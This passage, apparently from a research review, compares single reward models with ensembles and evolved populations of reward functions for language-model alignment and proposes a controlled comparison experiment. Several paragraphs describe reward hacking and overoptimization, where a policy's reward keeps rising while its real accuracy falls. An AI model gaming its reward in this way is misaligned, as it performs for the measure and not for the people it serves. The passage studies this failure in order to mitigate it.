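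Their ensembles had to pick the best of 32 solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Selecting by the plain mean of five judges' scores found a correct solution for 12 problems, selecting by the lowest score found one for 13, and using the best single judge found one for 9. No rule was clearly better than the mean. Averaged over all possible choices of judges, five judges beat one by 2.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). But the model that wrote the solutions was very weak, and only 3% of them were correct, so the result may not apply to stronger models.

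*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows the same limit during training. Four language models judged solutions to mathematics problems, and their average judgment served as the reward. The reward was smoother than with one judge, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

Fresh comparisons help with some shared errors because they cover the policy's current behavior. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulates repeated rounds of data collection and training. Overoptimization decreased from round to round, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization always remained. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, although it limited how far the policy could improve.

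These limits apply to populations too, because evolving only the last layer can't correct an error in the frozen features. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of low-rank adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that differed only in their last layer. This is a reason to evolve adapters if enough compute is available.

### The case for a single model

The strongest practical arguments for a single model are that gradients fit it quickly and that it tolerates slips better than lexicase selection does.

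A single averaged reward model also has more mature theory and testing. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, prove that a neural network fitted with the Bradley-Terry model comes close to the true differences in reward, given enough data and a sufficiently smooth reward function. They ran more than 12,000 experiments with six language models and six levels of label noise, far more than anyone has run on populations. Their proof assumes one true reward function, so it doesn't help when groups want different things. They also point out that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly to pick the best one, which supports the pass test as much as it supports a single model.

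A single model is easier to audit than a population. If a reviewer reads 200 ranked pairs to check one reward function, checking 100 functions separately means reading 20,000. Grouping similar candidates and reading only the pairs on which the groups differ would reduce this, but someone still has to decide how to group them. Standard training software also requires one number per response, so the population's scores have to be reduced to one by taking an average or a percentile, or by choosing one candidate. This extra step can also introduce mistakes, as in the scaling example.

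### The case for a population

A population of reward functions can preserve both sides of a disagreement that a pooled score hides. In the synthetic example, reducing the answers to one score per item makes it impossible to recover the two groups' favourites. With a population, one can also check whether a whole sequence of actions is bad for one group, as in the cleaning example.

Taking the lowest score across an ensemble of reward models protects against errors in training. It doesn't protect against neglect of a minority when every model is trained on the same pooled answers, because they all tend toward the same Borda ranking.

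Keeping a population of last layers takes almost no extra memory. A thousand layers of 4,096 weights each have about 4 million parameters in total, less than 0.1% of a model with 7 billion. But for a chatbot with one objective and no need for personalisation, the population offers little that a well-fitted single model doesn't, and distributional preference learning could provide a low percentile of the reward instead.

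### The missing comparison

Nobody has yet compared a population with good single-model and ensemble methods on the same data and computing budget. POPL's language-model test does not include an ensemble of separately trained reward models. EvoPref matched the computing budgets, but its population learned from automatic scores, while the single models learned from human comparisons.

A fair test could start with one frozen network and one set of comparisons from people whose identities are known to the researchers but hidden from the methods. Each of the following would get the same computing time, including any time spent on tuning:

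- one last layer fitted to all the answers by gradient descent;
- 100 last layers fitted by gradient descent to different random samples of the answers;
- a population selected by total passes;
- a population selected by lexicase selection.

Comparing the first two would show what an ensemble adds, and comparing the two populations would isolate the effect of lexicase selection. If the budget allows, the test should also include separately fine-tuned reward models, their weight average, and distributional preference learning. Every set of reward functions should be normalised in the same way, then scored by both its mean and the same low percentile.

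The researchers should then train a policy on each reward and ask new people from each group to judge the results. Repeating the test with 5%, 20% and 40% of answers from a minority, and with different slip rates, would show when a population starts to help. With frozen features, fitting the reward functions could take hours rather than weeks. Most of the money would go to training the policies and paying people to judge them.
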